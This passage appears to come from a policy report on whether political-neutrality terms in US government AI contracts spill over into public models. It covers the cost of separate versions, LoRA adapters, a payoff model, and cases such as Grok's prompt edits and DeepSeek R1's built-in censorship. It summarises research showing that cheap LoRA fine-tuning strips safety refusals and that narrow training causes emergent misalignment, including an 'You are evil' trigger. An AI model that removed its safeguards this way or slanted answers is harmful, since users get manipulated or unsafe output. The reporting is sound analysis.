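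The separate version also needs its own safety review, because the public model's safety results may not hold for it, even if the developer meant to change only its answers on political topics. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) found that further training on harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*).

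A government-only version makes the model more expensive to run. One copy of the weights on a group of chips can answer requests from many customers at once, but a second full copy needs its own chips, enough for the busiest hour. Many of them would sit idle in the evening, after most agency staff go home, and idle chips are expensive when computing power is scarce. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company attributed the loss mainly to computing power bought under short-term commitments, which cost more than its multi-year deals. A government-only version adds less cost where a government edition already runs on its own servers for security reasons, as OpenAI's does.

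Support costs also rise. When an agency reports a wrong answer, engineers have to check whether one or both models have the fault. They also have to write separate documentation and track which changes in each model require notifying the government.

The developer then has to do most of this again for every release. A new public model has new weights, so the changes made to the old one do not carry over, though the developer can reuse the sample answers and tests. The developer can save money by skipping releases, but then the EPA employee has an older model than the student. The Business Software Alliance feared much the same result from the ownership rules.

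Costs also rise with the number of versions. The Business Software Alliance warned that a new law on subcontracts could leave vendors with separate products for civilian and Pentagon orders, even under the same GSA contract. If two agencies also wanted political questions treated differently, the developer would have to pay for each separate model, and testing and review would cost about twice as much.

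### Prompts, filters and adapters

A customer system prompt avoids nearly all these costs. Someone writes a few paragraphs telling the model how to handle disputed questions, then tests and revises them. Processing the extra text with every request adds slightly to the running cost. The same prompt can usually be reused on the next model with some retesting. The main drawback is that prompts do not work reliably, so an agency may still get answers it dislikes.

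The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to accept something close to this. Contractors would make commercially reasonable efforts to implement the principles, or let government customers implement them. The agency would then be partly responsible for writing good instructions. This would suit vendors, but it also makes sense where an agency knows better than the developer what its staff need.

Filters are less useful here because they can block a one-sided answer but cannot replace it with a balanced one. The Business Software Alliance also saw a contradiction in the June draft, which told contractors to detect and reduce bias while the neutrality principle seemed to stop them from filtering outputs. A vendor that blocked a slanted answer could worry that an official would treat the filter as manipulation.

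An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves while the original weights stay the same. The most common method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers. For one such table, W, the company trains two much thinner tables, B and A, whose product has the same dimensions as W. The server then uses W + BA for the agency's requests and W for everyone else's.

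If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 262,000, or 1/256 as many. Hu, Shen, Wallis and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021) and cut the number of weights they had to train in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000. They also pointed out that one shared model can carry many adapters, which the operator swaps as needed.

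Training an adapter can be very cheap. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor to remove most of the refusals from models that Meta had released. They wanted to show a danger, but their result also means that a developer could change how a model handles a subject for a trivial sum. Those models were far smaller than today's leading ones, so the price is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic would pay.

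Adapters can hold a limited amount of new material. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines, 2025) reported that training an adapter matches full retraining on small and medium-sized sets of examples but falls behind on larger ones. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that adapters taught models less programming and mathematics than full retraining did, but also did less damage to their other abilities. Both results suggest that an adapter would suit a neutrality clause fairly well, because changing how a model words its answers on emissions limits needs few examples and the developer wants everything else to stay the same.

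A model with an adapter is still a separate version, because its effective weights differ from the public model's. The adapter makes serving much cheaper, since agencies and the public can share one copy of the original weights. But the developer still has to test the adapted model, review its safety and support it, and an adapter trained for one model will rarely work on its successor. So the cost per release depends mostly on how much testing and review the company thinks a small political change needs.

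### The choice as payoffs

A developer facing a neutrality condition can change the shared model, keep a separate version, rely on settings or withdraw from the contract. A few quantities, all for one year, are enough to compare these options. G is the profit from the government, and H is what the developer would lose among public customers if it changed the model for everyone. R is the number of releases a year, and v is the cost of preparing the separate version for each release. For settings, p is the chance that officials accept them, L is the developer's liability if they do not, and s is the cost of setting them up. The figures in the example are invented.

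| Response | Payoff | Invented example, in $ millions |
|---|---|---|
| Change the shared model | G − H | 20 − 4 = 16 |
| Keep a separate version | G − Rv | 20 − (6 × 1.5) = 11 |
| Use settings only | pG − (1 − p)L − s | (0.7 × 20) − (0.3 × 2) − 0.2 = 13.2 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the company changes the shared model, so the student's answers change along with the EPA employee's. But that result is easy to reverse.

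| What changes | Shared model | Separate version | Settings only | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 11 | 13.2 | Shared model |
| Officials are likelier to accept settings (p = 0.9) | 16 | 11 | 17.6 | Settings |
| The public dislikes the change and officials distrust settings (H = 12, p = 0.3) | 8 | 11 | 4.4 | Separate version |
| Agencies get only two releases a year (R = 2) | 16 | 17 | 13.2 | Separate version |
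| An adapter lowers the cost per release (v = 0.3) | 16 | 18.2 | 13.2 | Separate version |

The contract's value, G, is the same in the first two formulas, so it does not affect the choice between a shared change and a separate version. The shared change is better whenever H is less than Rv, which is $9 million in the original example. A bigger contract does make settings riskier, because the company loses G if officials reject them. Changing the shared model beats settings when H is less than (1 − p)(G + L) + s, which is $6.8 million in the example. The company therefore changes the public's model only if doing so would cost it less than $6.8 million among its other customers.

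Spillover is therefore most likely when public users barely notice the change. Suppose the agency wants the model to add a sentence on the cost of electricity whenever it discusses emissions limits. Few students would cancel a subscription over an extra sentence, so H is close to zero and a second model looks like a waste of money. If the agency wanted the model to deny that emissions warm the climate, customers would notice, newspapers would report it and H would be large. The company would then have good reason to limit the change to the agency or refuse it.

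H is negative if customers would welcome the change, in which case the company gains by making it for everyone, with or without a government contract. In the example, the contract changes the company's decision only when H is between zero and $6.8 million, meaning the public would mildly dislike the change. Outsiders would also find these changes the hardest to detect.

The formula for settings assumes that the company loses the contract as soon as officials reject them. Executive Order 14319 gives vendors a reasonable period to fix a problem, so a company could try settings first and change the shared model only if they failed. In the original example, this would be worth 20 − (0.3 × 4) − 0.2, or $18.6 million, which is more than any of the four responses on its own. The student's model would then change only in the 30% of cases where settings failed. Trying settings first is worthwhile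 whenever pH is greater than s, which here means H above about $290,000. Below that, the company would change the shared model immediately, because writing and testing a prompt would cost more than the complaints it would be expected to prevent.

How safe this approach is depends on how long the agency allows between a notice of noncompliance and termination. The Association for Competitive Technology complained that the June draft set no minimum period and asked for one. It also expected companies to raise their prices to cover the risk. If they did, the government would pay part of L itself.

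GSA's final clause, which sets a standard of reasonable efforts, probably raised the chance of acceptance. The Alliance for Digital Innovation had proposed that standard in April, MeriTalk reported. But agencies can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and the Association for Competitive Technology warned that agencies might interpret the same principles differently. A prompt that satisfied the EPA could fail at another agency.

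The Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include Anthropic and Google, proposed that the government benchmark models at the start, share the results and then work with vendors on improvements. This would make p easier to estimate. It could also increase spillover, because a company that learned of a weakness this way might well improve the model it sells to everyone.

Retraining the shared model is not certain to satisfy an agency either. If officials accepted the retrained model nine times in ten, and the company faced the same liability when they rejected it, the payoff from retraining would fall from $16 million to $13.8 million. Settings would be worth only slightly less, at $13.2 million. A company that does not trust the government's tests therefore has less reason to make a change that its other customers would have to accept.

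Many vendors do not have all four choices. Most contractors integrate or use someone else's model, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Without the developer's help, these contractors can usually only adjust the settings or withdraw.

### What government contracts are worth

Real values of G are hard to find, but Anthropic's are clearer than most because of its lawsuit and its plans to sell shares. The company expected more than half a billion dollars in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of continuing contracts and subscriptions) from the public sector in 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales, harm reputation*. More than $150 million in annual recurring revenue depended on existing and expected Defense Department contracts.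 Anthropic gave these figures to a court while arguing that it would suffer serious harm, so it had a reason to choose high ones.

Public-sector sales are still small beside the rest of Anthropic's business. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Nolan puts it at $17 billion in the third quarter alone. Four quarters at that level would come to $68 billion, so half a billion from the public sector would be less than 1% of the total. If a change to the shared model cost Anthropic even 1% of its revenue, it would lose more than the public sector was expected to bring in.

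Government business mattered much more to Anthropic a year earlier. The Pentagon agreement of July 2025, worth up to $200 million over its life, equaled about a seventh of the company's $1.4 billion revenue in the third quarter of that year. By the third quarter of 2026, the same sum was just over 1% of quarterly revenue, or about a day's sales. A developer that would have made awkward concessions for the contract in 2025 had much less financial reason to make them in 2026.

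Some government sales bring in almost nothing at first. OpenAI offers federal, state, local and tribal governments ChatGPT seats for $0 a month instead of $15 per user, and halves usage charges for eligible organisations. It says more than a million public sector professionals use its products. At the usual price, a million seats would bring in $180 million a year. OpenAI still earns something from usage, but it is presumably giving seats away with future sales in mind. Anthropic's head of public sector projected business worth multiple billions within five years. G should therefore include expected future profit, which a company may value highly even if this year's contract loses money.

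A company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue could easily pay the invented $9 million a year for a separate version. It might still refuse, because the work would take engineers and chips away from the main product and a second round of review could delay a release. For a small developer, $9 million might be more than the contract was worth. MeriTalk reported the Alliance for Digital Innovation's concern that smaller firms lack the resources to adapt their products for government use. Such a firm is more likely to change its only model or give up the sale, but a change to its model would reach fewer public users.

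A company that withdraws because it finds GSA's terms too strict may still be able to sell to agencies through other contracts, and Will reported in August that companies were warning they might have to do so. But Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms cost it business far outside defence. Its chief commercial officer told the court that the dispute had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million in total with financial institutions. One financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract.

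If withdrawal carries a penalty, a company may accept terms it would otherwise refuse. Suppose the seats are free, so G is zero, and the other figures stay as they were at the start. Changing the shared model would cost the company $4 million and relying on settings would cost $0.8 million, so it would do best to withdraw. If it expected withdrawal to cost $5 million in lost business elsewhere, it would choose settings. Even if it thought officials were certain to reject them, settings would cost $2.2 million, still less than changing the shared model. The company would retrain everyone's model only if officials made rejection much more expensive, for example by applying the same penalty to it.

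### Bradford's conditions

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European Union rules through companies' own choices. *The Brussels Effect* (2020) sets out five conditions for it. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers. And the company must find it impractical or too expensive to vary its product or conduct from one market to another.

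The US government meets the first condition only in part. It buys a great deal from many industries, but it was a minor customer for Anthropic in 2026. A developer that rejects a neutrality clause can still sell to everyone else. Agencies can partly enforce their terms by testing and suspending models, although enforcement was slow to start.

Political neutrality differs from most product rules because no single strict version satisfies every customer. A manufacturer that keeps a dangerous chemical out of its toys to satisfy the EU can sell the same toys in countries that allow it, and Bradford's account depends on this. But an answer on emissions limits that a federal official considers balanced may look slanted to a Californian school district or a German ministry, so a developer cannot satisfy all its customers by following the most demanding one. Factual accuracy fits Bradford's account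 much better, since hardly any customer will object to a correct figure for a plant's emissions.

Bradford distinguishes legal, technical and economic reasons why a company may be unable to offer separate versions of its product. No law requires a developer to give agencies and the public the same model. Technical obstacles are serious mainly for demands about general training data. For demands about tone and balance, the main obstacle is the cost of testing and supporting a separate version.

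The book also describes a later stage in which companies that have paid to meet a strict rule ask their own governments to impose it on competitors. A developer that had retrained its shared model for federal buyers would have a similar reason to want neutrality terms in state contracts, since its rivals might not yet meet them. There is little sign of this in the comments on GSA's drafts, where most of the industry groups asked for lighter terms.

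## Grok and DeepSeek: how a change to a shared model reaches its users

Neither of these cases resulted from a government purchase. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, edited the instructions for its chatbot Grok several times in 2025, sometimes after Musk had complained about an answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model under political limits that the Chinese state requires. But both companies changed something their users share, and outsiders recorded the effects, so the cases help to test the fourth step of the spillover argument, that public users receive a change made in a shared layer. xAI mostly changed system prompts, which it could reverse within hours or days, while DeepSeek put its limits into the weights, so every copy of the model has them.

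### Grok's instructions from May to July 2025

Anyone on X, Musk's social network, can tag Grok's account in a public thread and get a reply. This reply bot has its own system prompt. People can also chat with Grok privately, and businesses can use the model through an API.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the reply bot's prompt without authorisation. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide* quotes xAI's statement that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Users who asked about unrelated subjects got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that experts and a South African court have rejected. The replies stopped within hours. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI promised closer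 monitoring and tighter control over prompt changes, and said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub. xAI blamed the same change when Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews the Nazis had killed, so one edit may have affected two subjects.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a similar edit earlier, in February, that briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee for that edit as well.

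In July xAI changed Grok's prompt as a matter of policy. A few weeks earlier Grok had written that right-wing violence in America was more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence, and Musk had accused it of "parroting legacy media". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that an update on 6 July instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. By the morning of 8 July users were accusing Grok of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). The same day, Grok's account posted antisemitic stereotypes and praise for Hitler.

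| Date in July 2025 | What xAI changed | What users saw |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Added the instructions on media bias and "politically incorrect" claims | Answers further to the right, then antisemitic posts |
| 8–9 | Removed the "politically incorrect" instruction and froze the bot's public account | No public replies, though private chat still worked |
| 11 | Told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly | Grok had said on 8 July that there might be infinitely many genders, and now said there were two |
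| 12 | Restored a milder permission to be "politically incorrect" and reopened the account | Public replies resumed |
| 15 | Told Grok to reason independently of the stated beliefs of Musk and xAI | According to xAI, Grok stopped looking up Musk's views before answering |

Some of these dates come from the published prompt files, which *Who Controls the Conversation?* excerpts. News reports give slightly different dates, partly because xAI sometimes changed a prompt and its published copy on different days.

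It is still unclear which instructions caused the posts. NPR linked them to the "politically incorrect" instruction. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* reports that xAI blamed other instructions, which were active for 16 hours and included one to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. In a thread of extremist posts, Grok would therefore write more of the same. But Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025) notes that some of the wording xAI blamed did not appear in the company's published prompt history. Vought's memo allows agencies to ask vendors for their system prompts, and this episode suggests agencies should check whether the prompts they receive are complete.

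The damage seems to have stayed within one product. xAI's explanation concerned only the reply bot on X, and the company left private chat running while the bot's account was frozen. But the bot had a very large public audience and used the same prompt for everyone.

### Measuring Grok's political answers

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper tested the effect of changes to Grok's system prompt. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through the API, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the 6 July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

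By 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy, according to the newspaper passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Although Musk wanted a less "woke" chatbot, the answers to about a third of the questions (roughly 14) had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

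Editing to change a single answer may work better. Grok's answer for the greatest threat to Western civilisation was once "misinformation and disinformation", and Musk promised to fix it by morning. New England Public Media (2025) reported that the new answer was "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of Musk's.

The Times reporters also tested "Unprompted Grok", a product for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. If both products used the same weights, which seems likely, xAI was giving two groups of customers politically different answers from one model. This is good evidence for the reply that a company can use settings to limit a political change to some of its customers.

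Replaying an old prompt on a current model shows what the prompt does, but X users in May may have been using a version with different weights, so the test may not reproduce what they saw.

A prompt can also be a temporary fix. Users found that Grok 4, released that month, searched for Musk's opinions when they asked what it thought about a contested subject. In an explanation that Willison reproduces, xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and looked for the company's. xAI added a line to the prompt to stop this. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that a developer had written beside the new text that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". A vendor could respond to an agency's complaint in the same way, adding a sentence to the agency's prompt this week and retraining the shared model for the next release,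 in which case settings would only delay the spillover.

Later changes to Grok were harder to see. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. Scripted users revealed a political identity in small talk, asked about abortion, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. There were 50 conversations for each identity. Timoneda scored Grok's answers on a scale from 0, strongly against abortion, to 10.

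When Grok 3 took a position, it agreed with both liberal and conservative users. On a scale where 5 is neutral and higher scores are more liberal, its answers averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 stopped agreeing with liberals but still agreed with strong conservatives. Its answers averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 for liberals and 0.83 for strong conservatives. Both releases refused most of the time. If each refusal counts as a 5, the overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72, so a simple bias score would barely have shown the change.

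The cause is unknown, as Timoneda stresses. The change made Grok treat liberals and conservatives less alike, which is the opposite of what a neutrality clause requires. It did come after the March 2026 deadline for agencies to adopt the neutrality rules, which might suggest a link.

Grok also adjusted what it said about climate change to the user. On a scale where 10 matches the scientific consensus, Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 for users who gave no identity and 6.78 for strong sceptics. If the student had made a few sceptical remarks before asking about power plants and the EPA employee had not, they might get different answers even with the same weights and prompt. Anyone comparing a government edition with the public one therefore has to use identical conversations, not just the same final question.

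Outsiders may sometimes be able to detect a new prompt from a model's answers alone. *Don't Change My View* (2025) applied an auditing method to the published Grok 4 prompt and to a copy rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview, and reports results consistent with its earlier tests on short, artificial prompts. This was a single comparison using a deliberate slant, and a slight change in how a model discusses emissions limits would presumably be harder to detect.

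### DeepSeek's limits in the weights

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model without DeepSeek's app. If the app refuses to answer a question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the cause might be the weights or a filter that DeepSeek runs around them. A copy on a university's own servers doesn't have that filter, so a refusal there most likely comes from the weights.

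In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found the limits in both places. They used an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet to draw up 96 categories of sensitive topics. They generated questions on these topics, collected others from Reddit and Twitter, and dropped any that models from OpenAI or Meta treated as harmful. This filtering matters because models everywhere refuse some requests. An OpenAI model had refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese politics, often because the request itself was dangerous.

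The researchers then kept the roughly 10,030 questions that R1 would not answer properly. R1 refused outright only 2.7% of the time. Otherwise it skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a standard statement favourable to China, for example that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. A keyword filter could explain the refusals but probably not these statements. The statements are also harder to notice than refusals, because a user who knows little about Taiwan might take one for an ordinary answer.

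The researchers chose questions that produce this behaviour, so the number of questions doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter it. Finding the limits in both the app and a local copy also doesn't show how much the app's filters add. Measuring that would require asking both the same questions and counting the difference.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) attributes R1's limits to post-training under state-mandated constraints. It warns against treating those limits as either a thin mask over a neutral model or a permanent part of the model. It also says that outsiders cannot tell a closed model's trained behaviour from external filtering. This weakens API tests for spillover, because the company may still run its own filters on the API.

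The US government has measured the limits too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. NIST (2025) reported that they echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did. The comparison used three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The ratio doesn't measure how common such answers are, and CAISI used its own definition of a misleading narrative to judge a foreign competitor. Still, the result fits the university researchers' findings. Downloads of DeepSeek models on sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January, and each download came with whatever limits the weights contained.

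According to NIST, CAISI later published a "CCP alignment score" that covered Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. Its evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4 covered cyber security, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so that evaluation does not show whether V4 has the same political limits as R1.

Chinese models might also refuse political questions because they are more cautious about everything. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) sets out a way to check, using four Chinese and four US models and 58 pairs of political and non-political requests of similar severity. Suppose, as an invented example, that the Chinese models refused 60% of the political requests and 40% of the others, while the US models refused 35% of each. The extra political caution would be (60 − 40) − (35 − 35), or 20 percentage points. Eight models can support only a rough conclusion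 because there are only 70 ways to label four of them Chinese, so even the most extreme possible result would occur by chance about one time in 70.

### What Perplexity did to R1

Perplexity, a US company that runs an AI search engine, wanted to offer R1 to its users. It said it could not use the model's reasoning without first reducing the bias and censorship, eWeek reported. On 18 February 2025 it released a retrained version, R1 1776.

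Removing the limits took much more work than deleting a line from a prompt. There's AI For That's *R1 1776*, an entry in a product directory, reports that Perplexity identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, collected some 40,000 user prompts in several languages, and post-trained R1 on them. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the company then built a test set of more than 1,000 examples and used human annotators and other language models to judge whether the answers were evasive or sanitised. Perplexity reported that the new model was as good at mathematics and reasoning as R1.

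Perplexity produced a politically retrained version of R1 within weeks of the model's release, even though it had not built R1. That supports the view that a separate version is affordable, even for a company much smaller than OpenAI. It also suggests that an agency with a model's weights could reverse some political training itself. A customer of ChatGPT or Claude does not have the weights and would have to ask the developer to make the change.

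xAI could change the answers of everyone using its reply bot by editing one file. A change to open weights reaches people only when they install the new version, whether it adds or removes a political limit. For example, R1 1776 changed nothing for people who kept using DeepSeek's app or the original model they had already downloaded.

### From one subject to others

Separate versions stop a change from reaching other users, but training a model on one subject can also change its answers on others. If a developer trained a government-only model on balanced answers about emissions limits, the student's model would stay the same, but the EPA employee might also get different answers about immigration.

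The best-known evidence comes from work on "emergent misalignment", which Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025. They trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Other researchers have since found the same effect in several model families and after other kinds of training, such as on bad medical advice.

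Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment was broad but varied considerably between questions. They used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which answers would become misaligned. A developer might therefore be able to tell in advance where to look for side effects.

The experiments in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* are closer to a neutrality condition, because the training answers were dry and factually defensible, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, with answers that favoured either free markets or left-leaning policies. Another model scored the trained models' replies on ten other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The right-leaning training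 changed the average score by −0.186 and the left-leaning training by +0.168. Scores for replies to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

Ordinary workplace material had nearly as much effect. Training on 50 answers about hiring, performance reviews and office conflicts, written in the style of a human resources consultant who sees individual problems as systemic, moved the model 0.152 to the left. Training on 100 answers that preferred country music also raised the model's extremity score from 0.09 to 0.65 on prompts designed to draw out hard-right views.

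These numbers may overstate what a large developer would see. The shifts were much smaller in Google's open Gemma 3 model, at −0.04 and +0.09. On a separate set of opinion survey questions, GPT-4.1's score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Mixing an equal amount of general material into the training also reduced the shifts. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed significantly from the original on all ten subjects, while the right-leaning model differed significantly on only two.

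Part of the explanation may be that models store political leanings in components shared across topics. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained four small open models to lean left or right on one topic at a time. They looked for neurons, small computing units inside the model, whose activity differed between the left and right versions. About 4.35% mattered for every topic, and only 0.65% mattered for just one. When they copied the activity of the shared neurons from a right-leaning model into the original, its answers moved right across topics. Freezing these neurons during training reduced the spread to other topics by only 20% on average.

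Training with no intended political content can also change how a model answers political questions. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that training on ordinary language tasks, such as summarising and answering questions, changed models' scores on political tests, even with methods that alter very few weights. A government adapter could therefore have political side effects too.

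The direction of the shift can be hard to predict. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) tested the prediction that a model trained to support coastal teams would become more liberal and one trained to support southern teams would become more conservative. The models' answers to nine political questions changed, but without a clear pattern.

### Whether prompts can confine a political change

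A change made through a prompt seems less likely to spread to other subjects than one made through training. In the economics experiments, the researchers also tried putting five of the training examples into the original model's system prompt instead of retraining it. This produced most of the shift that training had produced on economics questions, but five right-leaning examples had little effect on other subjects.

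The wording of the prompt matters, though. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that giving open models a persona, such as an invented person with a job and interests, changed their scores on a political test. Larger models' scores moved across a wider range. An agency that told its chatbot to answer as a cautious energy economist might also change the opinions it expresses. A plain instruction to give the arguments on each side would probably change them less.

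A developer could also combine the two methods by training the shared model to behave in a certain way only when the agency's system prompt is present. The student would use the same weights without that prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested a related method by training a model on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model malicious and evil. The bad behaviour then rarely appeared without a prompt, but it returned easily with the prompt "You are evil", and to some degree even with a prompt about writing secure code. If political training worked the same way, a business customer whose own prompt resembled the agency's might get the government's version of an answer without knowing it.

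A company could also adjust the model while it runs. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing the output of particular internal components shifted models towards a chosen ideology in several languages, without retraining. The company could in principle apply such an adjustment only to an agency's requests, but it would still have to test the adjustment as carefully as a new prompt.

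### What this means for neutrality conditions

The Chinese state's requirements applied to what DeepSeek offered the public, whereas under a US procurement condition, a vendor may sell an agency one version of a model and give everyone else another. DeepSeek's R1 therefore shows how a political limit reaches users once it is in a model's weights, but it doesn't show how likely a federal contract is to put such a limit in the weights.

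xAI kept its editorial instructions for Grok out of its business product, and an American vendor could similarly keep an agency's version of a model separate from the public one. Grok is weaker evidence of whether a vendor would do so, because Musk wanted the public to get the new answers and xAI's business customers presumably did not want them. Under a neutrality clause, the agency wants the change, and the vendor has to decide whether the public would mind getting it too.

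Public attention was also a major reason xAI had to respond in Grok's case. Users were posting the chatbot's strangest replies within hours of a prompt change. A change as slight as an extra sentence about electricity prices would not attract such attention.

The training experiments apply most directly when a vendor corrects a model on a narrow set of complaints, as it might under the Energy Department's clause. Retraining on a few hundred new answers about emissions could also change answers that nobody had complained about. A large developer would normally mix those examples with a lot of other material and test the result, which should reduce the effect. The tests would also have to cover subjects the agency had not mentioned, since the experimenters found the unexpected changes in subjects outside the retraining.

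Most of these experiments used deliberately slanted answers, whereas a neutrality clause calls for balance. The economics researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on balanced answers to the same 200 questions, and it moved to the right on other subjects. They concluded that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with the original model. But GPT-4.1 had started slightly left of centre on the opinion survey, so the training may have moved it towards the middle. An official and a critic could therefore disagree about whether the model had lost a bias or gained one.

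## Political neutrality work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

In 2025 Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported work on making their public models more politically balanced, which is roughly what Executive Order 14319 requires of the models agencies buy. These models are therefore a better test of the spillover argument than Grok or DeepSeek. But no one has traced a change in these or any other public models to a term in a federal contract. All three companies began this work before the order, and Meta had already published its figures. Independent tests since the order have found neither a general move to the right nor a steady move towards balance.

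### Meta's figures for Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, more than three months before Trump signed the order. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the company wrote that all leading language models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and blamed this on the training data available on the internet. It said it wanted to remove bias and make sure Llama could articulate both sides of a contentious issue.

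Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. "Unequal" refusals, presumably cases where the model answered one side's question but not the other's, fell below 1%. Llama 4 also gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, at a rate Meta called comparable to Grok's. The announcement included neither the questions nor the scoring rules, so outsiders could not repeat the test.

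The change reached the public directly because Meta put the new models into its assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram Direct and let anyone download the weights.

When Meta acted, no federal neutrality condition existed. Experts quoted in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) thought the company was catering to the right's campaign against "woke" AI more than pursuing neutrality. Meta's use of Grok as its standard of comparison fits that view.

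### OpenAI's bias evaluation

OpenAI announced its project on 15 July 2025, eight days before the order. *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) describes several months of feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. OpenAI was also developing new tests, because people rarely ask ChatGPT to take a multiple-choice political quiz. OpenAI may have known by then that an order was coming, but the months of sessions suggest the project started earlier.

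The results came out on 9 October in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The company wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. On immigration, for example, one version complained of "racist border militarization" and another asked why the military was not guarding the border. GPT-5 thinking, itself one of the models under test, graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults:

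- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's own reference answers scored above zero. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

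OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, most of which are not about politics. If one response in 200 were political (an invented figure), up to 2% of political answers could be biased under the same estimate.

OpenAI said it did this work because people will only use ChatGPT to learn if they trust it to be objective. GPT-5 came out in early August, about two weeks after the order, so OpenAI must have done nearly all of its training beforehand. The order can therefore hardly have caused the 30% improvement, though it may have given OpenAI a reason to publish the result.

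### Anthropic's even-handedness evaluation

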